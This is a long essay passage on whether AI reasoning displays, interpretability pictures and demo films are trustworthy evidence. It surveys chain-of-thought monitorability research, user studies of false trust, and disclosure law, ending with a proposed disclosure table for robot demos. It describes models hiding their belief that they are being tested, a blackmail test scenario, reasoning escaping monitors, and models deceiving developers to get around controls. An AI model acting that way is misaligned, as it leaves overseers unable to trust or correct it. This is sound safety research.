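Experiments that edit the reasoning support this distinction. Amii describes work by Lanham and colleagues (2023), who cut off parts of a model's chain of thought or inserted mistakes, and then let it continue to an answer. On difficult sets of questions, accuracy fell sharply, and mistakes near the beginning lowered it most. On easy sets, accuracy barely changed even when the researchers removed all of the reasoning. Amii concludes that nobody should use the chain of thought to ensure safety or even to debug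 a model. That is too sweeping, because the results on difficult questions show that the model's answers depended on the written reasoning.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that when models reason in human language, overseers have an unusual opportunity to look for an intention to misbehave. It also concedes that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed and warns that developers' later decisions could destroy the opportunity.

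A clean chain of thought can be much stronger evidence of safety on hard tasks than on easy ones. Suppose that a harmful plan is so complicated that a model has to write it out, that the raw text reveals such plans 95 per cent of the time, and that harmless runs never look suspicious. A reader who starts at even odds and sees a clean chain of thought should then put the probability of harm at about 5 per cent. At the disclosure rate of the 2025 hint tests, the probability would be 43 per cent. The 95 per cent figure is invented, but the example illustrates why a poor score on multiple-choice hints doesn't make all monitoring worthless, and how much the value of monitoring depends on the model needing to write out its plan.

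The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, reports that models' ability to reason without writing it down improves as developers get better at pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

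OpenAI acknowledged at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that the model writes out its reasoning less often than its predecessors did, and said that this was not deliberate (Mills, 2026, *AI models are becoming unknowable*). Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A 2026 model may no longer need to write out its reasoning to solve a problem that required a 2025 model to do so. In that case, the older argument for trusting the model's written reasoning would not apply. Users might not notice, because the newer model can still write a fluent explanation.

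Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, suggest that developers can reverse some of the loss. They describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when knowing its reasoning makes its output easier to predict. This helped on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. On others, it made monitors better at predicting unsafe responses.

Being able to predict the output may be enough for safety monitoring, but it isn't the same as faithfulness. In the planet example, a reader could predict the answer D perfectly from the argument about gas giants, even though that argument leaves out the professor. Bakker and Anwar also report that their training made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer, which is closer to what faithfulness requires.

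### Heat maps and the 2018 sanity checks

If a model's written reasoning can leave things out, an alternative is to look inside the model. The oldest pictures of this kind come from image classifiers, which write no reasoning. A saliency map colours the parts of a photograph that mattered most to the classifier's decision. In the simplest version, software calculates how much the score for "bird" would change if each pixel changed slightly, and draws the most influential pixels brightest. The result often looks like a glowing outline of the bird, so viewers may conclude that the classifier relied on the right part of the photograph.

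In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on what the classifier has learned. They replaced a trained network's connection strengths with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. A scrambled classifier no longer recognises birds, so a map that explains its decisions ought to change completely. Maps from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, barely changed when the researchers scrambled the upper layers. Plain gradient maps and those from a third method, Grad-CAM, did change.

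The researchers also trained networks on photographs with shuffled labels, so there was nothing sensible to learn, and some methods still produced similar maps. They pointed out that an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines and involves no training, makes pictures much like the maps that failed. People had been reading the outline of the bird as evidence about the classifier, but it was mostly evidence about the photograph.

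Passing these checks shows only that a map responds to the network's training, not that it is accurate. Even an accurate map shows where the important pixels are but not which features the network detected in them. Bright pixels on a bird's wing could mean that the classifier relied on the wing's shape, its colour or a texture common in photographs of birds.

### Feature diagrams

While a language model works, its state at each point is a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers often train a second model to express those numbers as a combination of features, each responding to something recognisable, such as a mention of a city or a request that the language model should refuse. Researchers then draw an attribution diagram, which joins features with arrows to show which ones contributed to an answer.

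These diagrams can reveal what the model's own text gets wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum's rough size, another computed its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the one.

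The published diagrams are also a selection. The researchers estimated that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. To their credit, they reported this success rate, which promotional films leave out. But people who see only a neat diagram will probably not guess that three out of four attempts produced nothing as clear. Each diagram also simplifies the network, because it shows the second model's approximation of it and omits many of the weaker arrows.

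A diagram becomes much stronger evidence when researchers use it to predict the effect of a change and then make the change. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports an example, which the researchers ask readers to treat as preliminary. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent. The diagram suggested that a feature linked to refusal was directing the model's attention away from the correct option. When the researchers suppressed that feature, accuracy rose to 93 per cent.

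Suppressing the feature recovered 58 of the 67 lost answers, which would be very unlikely if the diagram had nothing to do with how the model worked. The remaining nine suggest that something else was also involved. The experiment doesn't prove that "refusal" is the best name for the feature, since suppressing it would have had the same effect whatever it was called.

### Translating activations into words

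A newer kind of display turns activations directly into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. The first describes a set of activations in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have carried much of the information in the activations.

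In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so in its text. Such beliefs matter for staged tests like Anthropic's blackmail scenario, where the model behaved very differently depending on whether it had written that the situation was real.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward descriptions that are faithful or easy to interpret. A description could read like a transcript of the model's thoughts but contain a phrase that helps the second copy rebuild the numbers and means something different to a human reader. The researchers therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods, and an unchecked description deserves much less weight.

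The choice of method can also change what a display shows. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an improvement to the Jacobian lens, a tool that lists concepts a model represents partway through its computation. The original version averaged its measurements over many positions in the text, and some very noisy ones corrupted the average. The new version largely discards the groups of measurements that give poor readouts, then filters out spurious words. It finds the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably, but it also makes the display look cleaner than the underlying data, as a tracker does when it steadies a pedestrian's icon on a car's screen.

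Researchers disagree about how much pictures of a model's internals can show. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts together, and that most neurons in even the largest models are now understandable without a second model to separate the concepts. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls this a working hypothesis. If he is right, a future diagram could describe the network itself rather than an approximation of it.

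Two of the largest interpretability teams have lowered their ambitions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's researchers had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving specific safety problems. Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December 2026. His team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but this proved difficult. It now focuses on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because it expects models' written reasoning to become a worse guide to their behaviour.

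The team now relies most on tools that translate internal activity into text. According to Lindsey, Anthropic bases monitors for models in use on these tools, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A readout of harmful intent is therefore a good reason to investigate a model, but a readout that shows no such intent is not enough to declare the model safe.

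## How non-experts respond to visible reasoning and technical pictures

Most people who see a model's reasoning can't examine its activations or run a hint test, so they judge the answer from the text on the screen. That text might make them report more trust in the system, agree with it more often, or get better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Many experiments measure only one or two of these effects, but a display can increase trust and agreement while making people worse at noticing errors.

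### Trust, agreement and error detection

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets half of them wrong. One group of readers sees only the answers. A second group also sees fluent reasoning that makes every answer sound convincing, and a third sees notes on the weakest step in each answer. The table gives invented results.

| Display | Trust rating (out of 7) | Right answers accepted (of 50) | Wrong answers accepted (of 50) | Correct judgements (of 100) | Accepted answers that are wrong |
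|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 4.0 | 35 | 20 | 65 | 36% |
| Fluent reasoning | 5.2 | 45 | 35 | 60 | 44% |
| Notes on weak steps | 3.6 | 42 | 10 | 82 | 19% |

A company that compared trust ratings would choose to show the fluent reasoning, even though people who read it caught only 15 of the 50 wrong answers. It would make the same mistake if it compared how often people accepted the answers, because those who read the reasoning accepted 80, compared with 55 for people who saw only the answers.

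The last column measures false trust, which means accepting an answer that is wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, define its rate as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust rate = P(wrong) × P(accepted | wrong) / P(accepted)

The false trust rate depends on how often the system makes mistakes and on how well people judge its answers. If only 5 of the 100 answers were wrong, readers of the fluent reasoning might still accept 90 per cent of the right answers and 70 per cent of the wrong ones. Their false trust rate would fall to about 4 per cent, but they would be no better at catching mistakes. It therefore also helps to look at the share of wrong answers that people accept.

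### Reasoning and hiring decisions

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 people to act as hiring managers in a preregistered experiment, reported in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*. Participants studied ten past decisions, then judged each of 40 candidates twice, first on their own and again after seeing an AI's recommendation. They earned 7.5 cents for every correct decision.

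For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI saw the same ratings for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which had the most weight in the formula that determined the right answers. The AI never had this rating, and the researchers told participants so. One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking. A second group saw one line of reasoning, and a third saw three that led to the same recommendation.

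| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, same information | Agreement with the AI, person knows more | Accuracy gained in the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

When people knew more than the AI, seeing its reasoning led them to follow the AI in about four more decisions out of every 100. The effect was modest but in the wrong direction, because the AI lacked the most important fact about each candidate.

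The last column may overstate the harm because it measures improvement over the first phase. In that phase, the AI was more accurate than people working alone, and showing its reasoning made people slightly more accurate by leading them to follow it. People who start with a higher score improve less, even if they finish with the same score as everyone else.

### Explanations for and against an answer

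Palod and colleagues recruited high-school graduates, in five groups of 25, to judge answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from a highly competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants mostly could not solve the problems themselves. Each saw eight answers by DeepSeek's R1 model, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust rate |
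|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments both persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right, but their figures support this only for the one-sided argument, which increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Compared with people who saw no explanation, people who saw the full reasoning accepted more of the right answers and almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. The group with no explanation also had the highest false trust rate. The researchers attribute this to participants' limited knowledge, but every group had that limitation.

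Giving arguments on both sides looks most promising, since it produced the lowest false trust rate and the fewest accepted errors, but the evidence is still weak. Each acceptance figure comes from about 100 judgements, and the paper's main text reports no significance tests. Even if all the judgements were independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 54.2 and 46.9 per cent about three times in ten. Among people who said they could not solve the problem at all, the full reasoning produced a slightly lower false trust rate than the two-sided arguments (43.9 per cent against 45.9).

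People's ratings were a poor guide to which explanations helped them. In 83 per cent of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5 per cent for the full reasoning. But the argument could not show how R1 had reached its answer, because a different model wrote it afterwards. When people called the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87 per cent of the answers and judged 56 per cent correctly. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 36 per cent and judged 67 per cent correctly. They gave these ratings after judging the answers, so some may have called the reasoning helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion.

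The hiring and exam experiments both suggest that people accept more of an AI's answers when they can see its reasoning. The experiments differ on whether this does harm, probably because the hiring managers knew a fact that the AI lacked, while the exam participants had little knowledge of their own to set aside. If so, visible reasoning is most likely to mislead people who have good grounds for disagreeing with the system.

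### Flawed steps and confident wording

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in a model's reasoning to find out which mistakes readers notice. Each of 800 online participants saw a picture, a description of a social situation, and an AI's reasoning and verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers started with flawless reasoning and, in some versions, removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

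| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Agreement (out of 7) | Trust (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers trusted the reasoning considerably less when it contained contradictions or invented details, but they were much worse at noticing a missing step. Across all the flawed versions, people who missed the error gave an average trust rating of 3.12, close to the rating for flawless reasoning, while people who noticed it gave an average of 1.99.

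Park and colleagues examined ordinary explanations from six models and also found that omissions were the most common flaw. This is especially concerning for reasoning summaries, which always leave something out.

The researchers also varied the wording, using phrases such as "it is evident that" in the confident version and words such as "might" in the hedged one. With confident wording, 40.5 per cent of readers reported an error, compared with 47.0 per cent for neutral wording, but the average trust rating was 2.70 for both. The percentages appear to include responses to the flawless explanations, since the three flawed types alone would average about 58 per cent. Confident wording may therefore have led readers to raise fewer false alarms as well as to miss more real errors.

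In a smaller experiment, the confidence expressed in the model's reasoning did affect trust. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, gave 68 people six factual questions each, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The model's reasoning ended with a sentence expressing certainty, one expressing hesitation, or neither. People accepted 96 per cent of the answers when the reasoning ended with certainty, 91 per cent when it ended with neither and 84 per cent when it ended with hesitation. Their trust in the information averaged 4.14, 3.97 and 3.75 out of 5, respectively.

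The results of the two experiments may differ because Sun and colleagues made confidence much easier to notice. Their participants saw all three endings in turn, and each ending was a direct statement about the model's certainty. Park and colleagues showed each participant only one explanation, with a few words changed, so participants had nothing to compare it with.

Sun and colleagues also varied whether the reasoning was correct, and people accepted 94 per cent of answers with correct reasoning and 86 per cent with flawed reasoning. In the study's published example, the answer is right in both versions. The flawed reasoning puts Miami in California but still concludes that it isn't on the West Coast. If the other questions followed this pattern, people who were put off by the flawed reasoning rejected right answers. It would still be reasonable for them to trust the system less, since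 a model that reasons badly may get the next question wrong.

### Thinking text with no effect on the advice

Visible "thinking" text can change how people see a chatbot even when the text plays no part in producing the answer. In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), 234 people told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and a situation that had upset them. Before the advice appeared, some saw five seconds of text about the chatbot's wish to be supportive, others saw text about its reliance on evidence and expertise, and a control group saw no thinking text. The researchers generated the advice separately, using the same instructions for everyone.

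The supportive text raised ratings of the chatbot's empathy to 55.6 out of 100, compared with 45.8 in the control group. The expert-sounding text raised a combined score for understanding and trust from 61.7 to 71.6 but did not significantly increase ratings of the chatbot's competence.

The thinking text had no influence on the advice, so these differences can't be due to better advice. The five-second wait might explain part of the gap between the control group and the others, but not why people found the supportive chatbot more emotionally responsive than the expert-sounding one, since both groups waited equally long. Like the passengers who rated displays in simulated cars, these participants reported how the system made them feel, and Cox and colleagues did not test whether the participants could tell good advice from bad.

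### Finding the step that matters

The layout of the reasoning may affect how well people check it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, asked 50 people to look for planted errors in reasoning presented in six formats. Readers found the faulty step 95.5 per cent of the time in plain step-by-step text, but only 57.1 per cent of the time when the model set out a plan and then carried it out.

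The plan-first format also produced more false alarms, 19.2 per cent compared with 7.7 per cent. These percentages would match five and two people out of 26, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

In this experiment, people detected errors best with plain text, and they also rated it highest for how far they would rely on it and how easy it was to understand. Lim and colleagues emphasise that the format people preferred was not the one that helped them most, but only 13 people chose the plan-first format as their favourite, compared with 11 for plain text.

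Readers struggle to work out how one sentence in a model's reasoning influenced another. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, gave 80 graduates 50 questions about models' solutions to simple arithmetic problems. Participants had to choose which of four earlier sentences, if removed, would change what the model wrote at a marked point. They were right 29 per cent of the time, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A background in science or engineering made no difference.

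In one question, a man runs several 60-metre sprints. At the marked point, the model had written "Each sprint is 60 meters." The sentence that influenced this was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Many readers would expect it to depend on the earlier sentence that gives the distance, but the model could write the same thing without that sentence because the distance was also in the original problem.

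Levy and colleagues treat this as evidence against taking reasoning text at face value. It is good evidence that people can't reconstruct a model's process by reading the text, which is a separate problem from whether the text is faithful. It has less bearing on whether people can check the argument. Someone who chose the wrong sentence about the sprints could still work out the total distance and spot a mistake in the model's answer.

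### When people check what they read

Even if a display makes people more cautious, they may not act on their caution. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) asked 26 NASA researchers to edit AI-written text about scientific papers. One interface let them click on a sentence to see the passage it came from. The other also broke the AI's answers into separate claims, matched each one to evidence in the papers, and marked claims without support.

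The more detailed interface lowered average trust in the AI from 4.22 to 3.68 out of 7, a medium-sized effect (standardised difference 0.44). It did not significantly change how much of the AI's draft participants kept. On a scale where 1 means no edits, their final texts averaged 0.75 with the detailed interface and 0.73 with the simpler one.

Time pressure is one likely reason, since the researchers had suggested about 20 minutes for each task and more than half of the participants mentioned the shortage of time. The measure of reliance is also imperfect, because someone who checks a claim and finds it correct has no reason to edit it. One participant asked questions to verify the answers and then left the text unchanged. The participants were experienced researchers, so the result may not apply to the general public.

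Records of real conversations give a broader picture, but they can't establish cause and effect. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to classify users' replies in two large collections of chats, one shared publicly and the other shared by agreement for research. In 368,644 exchanges, the user replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Users asked for support for the AI's answer or disputed it in 28.7 per cent of these exchanges, and carried on without visibly questioning it in the rest.

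About 32 per cent of the answers seemed to appeal to research, reports, experts or some other authority, while only 1.3 per cent contained a web address. A small manual check suggested that about a third of the apparent appeals were false matches. Allowing for these, appeals to authority were still about 16 times as common as web addresses.

Visible reasoning had no consistent association with how people responded. In the publicly shared chats, it was linked more with disputing an answer than with asking for support, while in the other collection the reverse was true. Users may have checked answers elsewhere, which the records would not show, so the 28.7 per cent figure does not measure how often people verify what an AI tells them.

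### Visible effort and technical imagery

Visible reasoning might win people over because they value work they can see. In *The Labor Illusion* (2011), Ryan Buell and Michael Norton tested simulated travel and dating websites and found that people could prefer a site that made them wait while it showed its work to one that gave the same results immediately.

In the hiring experiment, people agreed with the AI about equally often whether its reasoning was extensive or brief, even though the extensive version took longer to appear on the screen. If the reasoning had worked mainly as a sign of effort, the longer version should have won more agreement. The group without reasoning also saw a message that the AI was thinking, so a sign of effort alone did not match the effect of the text. Sun and colleagues found no significant difference when they delayed the reasoning.

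Comments from the chatbot study give the idea some support. One participant trusted that the chatbot was "taking its time to answer me seriously", though another was irritated by the wait. Visible effort may well make a service seem more caring, but it does not explain the agreement results very well. A simpler explanation is that reasoning usually contains arguments for the answer, which some readers find convincing. This would fit the exam experiment, where people accepted 66 per cent of all answers after a one-sided argument but 57 per cent after arguments on both sides.

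Another possible explanation is that technical imagery lends authority to a claim. In 2008 the psychologists David McCabe and Alan Castel reported that students rated the reasoning in short neuroscience articles more highly when the articles came with a brain image than when they came with a bar chart or no picture. The finding became well known, but in 2013 Robert Michael and colleagues published ten replications with nearly 2,000 people and found that a brain image had little or no effect.

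The evidence that technical language influences non-experts is stronger. Also in 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues found that irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to non-experts. Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues reported a similar effect in 2015, but found that adding a brain image made no further difference. The higher trust scores for the expert-sounding chatbot are consistent with this effect of wording.

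None of the experiments on AI reasoning described here showed people a heat map or a diagram of a model's features, so their results can't establish whether such pictures make a safety claim more convincing. The brain-image replications are a reason to doubt that a picture persuades people just by looking technical. A heat map could still mislead people by appearing to show, for instance, that a classifier recognised a bird by its outline.

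### From single answers to safety claims

Nearly all of these participants judged individual answers or pieces of advice, so we can only infer how the results apply to safety claims. The moral judgements may be the most similar to safety claims, because readers had no simple way to look up the right answer.

Reading a model's reasoning could be a weak safety check when harmful behaviour is rare. Suppose one transcript in 1,000 leaves out a step that would reveal a harmful plan, and a reviewer performs as the readers in Park and colleagues' experiment did. After reading all 1,000, the reviewer would have roughly a 39 per cent chance of having flagged the harmful transcript, and would also have flagged about 155 harmless ones. Trained reviewers with more time might do much better, but none of these experiments tested them.

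## Disclosure rules that would make displays informative

Viewers of a film rarely think about the failed takes, and readers of a model's reasoning often overlook a missing step. General warnings to be sceptical do little to help, so it makes more sense for the publisher of a display to supply the missing facts. Existing laws help somewhat, mostly by banning false statements.

### A sandpaper test without sandpaper

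In a television commercial for Colgate-Palmolive's Rapid Shave, an announcer promised to prove that the shaving cream could soften even sandpaper. Someone spread the cream on sand-covered plexiglass that looked like sandpaper, and a razor immediately shaved it clean. Rapid Shave could soften real sandpaper enough to shave, but only after about 80 minutes of soaking, and real sandpaper would have looked like coloured paper on the televisions of the time.

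The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US law on deceptive advertising, ordered the company and its advertising agency to stop using undisclosed props in such tests. An appeals court twice refused to enforce that part of the order because it thought a prop deceived nobody as long as the commercial portrayed the product's performance accurately.

The Supreme Court sided with the commission. Chief Justice Warren (1965), in *Federal Trade Commission v. Colgate-Palmolive Co*, assumed for the sake of argument that the cream worked as shown and that the company had run a real test. The commercial was still deceptive, because viewers thought they were watching the test themselves and didn't have to take the seller's word for it. Warren compared this to inventing a celebrity's endorsement or a testing agency's certificate. An advertiser could still film mashed potato in place of ice cream,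 as long as the potato wasn't offered as proof of anything.

This reasoning fits some AI displays well. A hidden operator who steers a robot is like the plexiglass, because the audience thinks it is watching the software at work. Google's defence of its Gemini film, that the prompts and outputs were real, resembles Colgate's argument that buyers care only whether the product performs as shown. The resemblance doesn't establish that Google broke the law, because the commission's order covered tests presented as proof of a claim that would help sell the product, and Google could argue that its film was an illustration.

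The ruling helps much less against selection. If a company films a real robot doing a real task and publishes the twentieth attempt, the film uses no props and viewers see a real run. The general ban on deceptive practices might still apply if the company used the film to claim reliability, but Warren's opinion contains no rule about failed attempts. The ban applies to commerce, so it probably wouldn't cover a campaigner who publishes a misleading crash film but has nothing to sell.

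### What California and Britain let carmakers say

In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted an administrative law judge's finding that "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading names for Tesla's driver-assistance features. According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), Tesla had also advertised a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The judge proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" before suspending its dealer licence.

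Tesla stopped using the name in its California marketing, and the DMV announced in February 2026 that it would not suspend either licence, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). The company had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving". It also sued to overturn the finding, arguing that the DMV had never proved that customers were confused. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*, which is highly critical of the company, counters that about a third of buyers in Tesla's own poll were at least partly confused by the names. That is a large share for a poll Tesla commissioned, but a partly confused buyer may still know that the car needs a driver.

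The decision covered written marketing from May 2021 onwards, so the 2016 film captioned "The car is driving itself" was not part of the case. The decision also did not require Tesla to publish any figures. A buyer who reads "(Supervised)" learns that she has to watch the road, but not how often she will have to take over.

When buyers themselves sue as a group, they face a different problem, because they may have to show that they all saw the claim. In October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let thousands of Californians sue Tesla jointly over its claim that its cars had the hardware for full self-driving. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) explains that the buyers couldn't show this. The court did not decide whether the claim was false. The same difficulty could arise with any film that some customers watched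 in full, others saw as a clip and others only heard about.

Britain's rules will be stricter. Part 4 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* contains two marketing offences, both due to take effect on 7 January 2027. One reserves certain terms for vehicles the government has authorised as self-driving. The *Automated Vehicles (Marketing Restrictions) Regulations 2026* list eight, including "driverless", "self-driving" and "drive itself". The other offence covers business communications likely to confuse road users about whether an unauthorised vehicle can travel "autonomously, safely and legally". A guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026), puts the maximum penalty at two years in prison and an unlimited fine. Courts can also order a business to publish a correction.

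Under these rules, a carmaker could hardly use Tesla's 2016 caption in a British advertisement, because the ban extends to grammatical variations of "drive itself". Proving that the car had completed the route wouldn't help much. For the confusion offence, the Act requires courts to assume that an unauthorised vehicle can't drive itself safely and legally, so the parties don't have to argue about what one successful run shows. "Autopilot" is not on the list, so a prosecutor would probably have to rely on the confusion offence. A business has a defence to that charge if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions to avoid confusing people, which gives it a reason to label its films clearly.

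Elsewhere in Europe, Tesla renamed its software Tesla Assisted Driving in October 2026 after pressure from regulators, according to IBTimes UK's *Tesla Renames FSD in Europe* (2026).

The British offences cover only whether a car can be described as self-driving. Once the government has authorised a vehicle, its maker can use all eight terms, and neither offence requires the maker to publish a crash rate or say how many takes it filmed for an advertisement. The offences do not cover robots or language models.

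### False statements about catastrophic risk

California and New York have passed laws about statements by the developers of the most powerful AI models. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) prohibits these developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

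New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses almost the same words and, according to the State Senate's website, takes effect on 1 January 2027. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, while New York can fine one up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. In both states, only the attorney general can bring the case. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller developers of such models, but the fines in both laws apply only to large ones.

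Catastrophic risk here covers only a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through means such as a biological weapon, an autonomous cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A household robot that scalds its owner and a driverless taxi that drags one pedestrian both fall far below this threshold.

Even for catastrophic risks, the required reports can omit information a reader would need to judge a display. Large developers must summarise their risk assessments, give the results and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They don't have to say how many versions of a test they tried, how they picked the transcripts they published or whether the reasoning in them is raw. Both laws also require developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls in a way that materially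 increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour. Anthropic would therefore not have had to report its blackmail scenario. This exception is sensible because a duty to report would give researchers a reason not to run such tests.

Verification is another weakness. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In November 2026 the attorney general sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). But that suit followed cybersecurity incidents, and a misleading safety claim that has not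 yet led to an incident is much less likely to attract attention.

### Nine items for one robot

A better rule would specify what must accompany a display. Suppose a company wants to show that its household robot can carry a cup of hot tea from the kitchen to an armchair. It announces 40 runs in advance, one in each of 40 homes that it picks at random from 400 volunteers. A run succeeds if the cup arrives within five minutes with nothing spilled and no human help.

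The robot succeeds in 26 runs. A minder steps in on nine others, and in the remaining five the robot spills the tea or runs out of time. Nobody is hurt. The robot also has an app, which shows a map of the objects it has registered and a written explanation of what it is doing. The company could then publish one run with these details:

| Item | What the company states | Error it corrects |
|---|---|---|
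| Denominator | There were 40 runs, and 26 succeeded | Taking one good run for the usual result |
| Selection rule | The company drew the published run by lot from all 40 | Treating a chosen run as a random one |
| Interventions and teleoperation | A minder stepped in on 9 runs, and nobody steered the robot remotely | Crediting the robot with a person's work |
| Edits and speed | The film is one continuous shot at four times normal speed | Thinking the robot is faster or smoother than it is |
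| System version | All runs used version 3.2, which is on sale now | Applying the result to a different product |
| Known failures | Most failures happened in homes with thick rugs | Assuming the average applies everywhere |
| Link between display and decision | The map shows the same object list that the robot uses to plan its route | Assuming that whatever is on a screen guides the machine |
| Raw or summarised reasoning | A second model writes the explanations as summaries | Assuming that the original reasoning contained nothing else |
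| Who checked | A testing firm, paid by the company, watched all 40 runs | Mistaking the company's word for outside evidence |

The most important facts fit in a caption on the picture, such as "Run 17 of 40, chosen at random. 26 runs succeeded without help. Shown at 4× speed." The rest can go on a linked page.

With 26 successes in 40 runs, the observed success rate is 65 per cent. The true rate, *p*, could plausibly be any value for which 0.65 is within 1.96 standard errors of *p*:

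|0.65 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/40)

This gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from just under 50 to about 78 per cent, so the company could not quite claim that the robot succeeds more often than it fails, and certainly not that it succeeds four times out of five.

The company has to define success before the runs begin. Otherwise it could later count the nine runs in which a minder helped and, from the same 40 runs, report 35 successes (88 per cent, with an interval from about 74 to 95 per cent) instead of 26 (65 per cent).

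Without a selection rule, even a film of several runs in a row can mislead. If each run is independent and succeeds 65 per cent of the time, 40 runs have an 87 per cent chance of including at least five successes in a row. The company could publish that streak, uncut, as five successes out of five.

The overall rate can also hide a pattern. Suppose 12 of the 40 homes had thick rugs, and the robot succeeded in only two of those but in 24 of the other 28. Its success rate would be 17 per cent in homes with rugs and 86 per cent elsewhere, so the overall 65 per cent would be a poor guide for any buyer. The list therefore needs to include known failures as well as a count.

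### Forty runs without an injury

Nobody was hurt in the company's 40 runs, but by the rule of three the injury rate could still be as high as about 7.5 per cent. That would be an injury roughly every 13 days for an owner who asks for one cup of tea a day. Nobody would expect a rate that high, but these runs can't rule it out. The company would need about 30,000 runs without an injury to support a claim of less than one injury in 10,000 cups.

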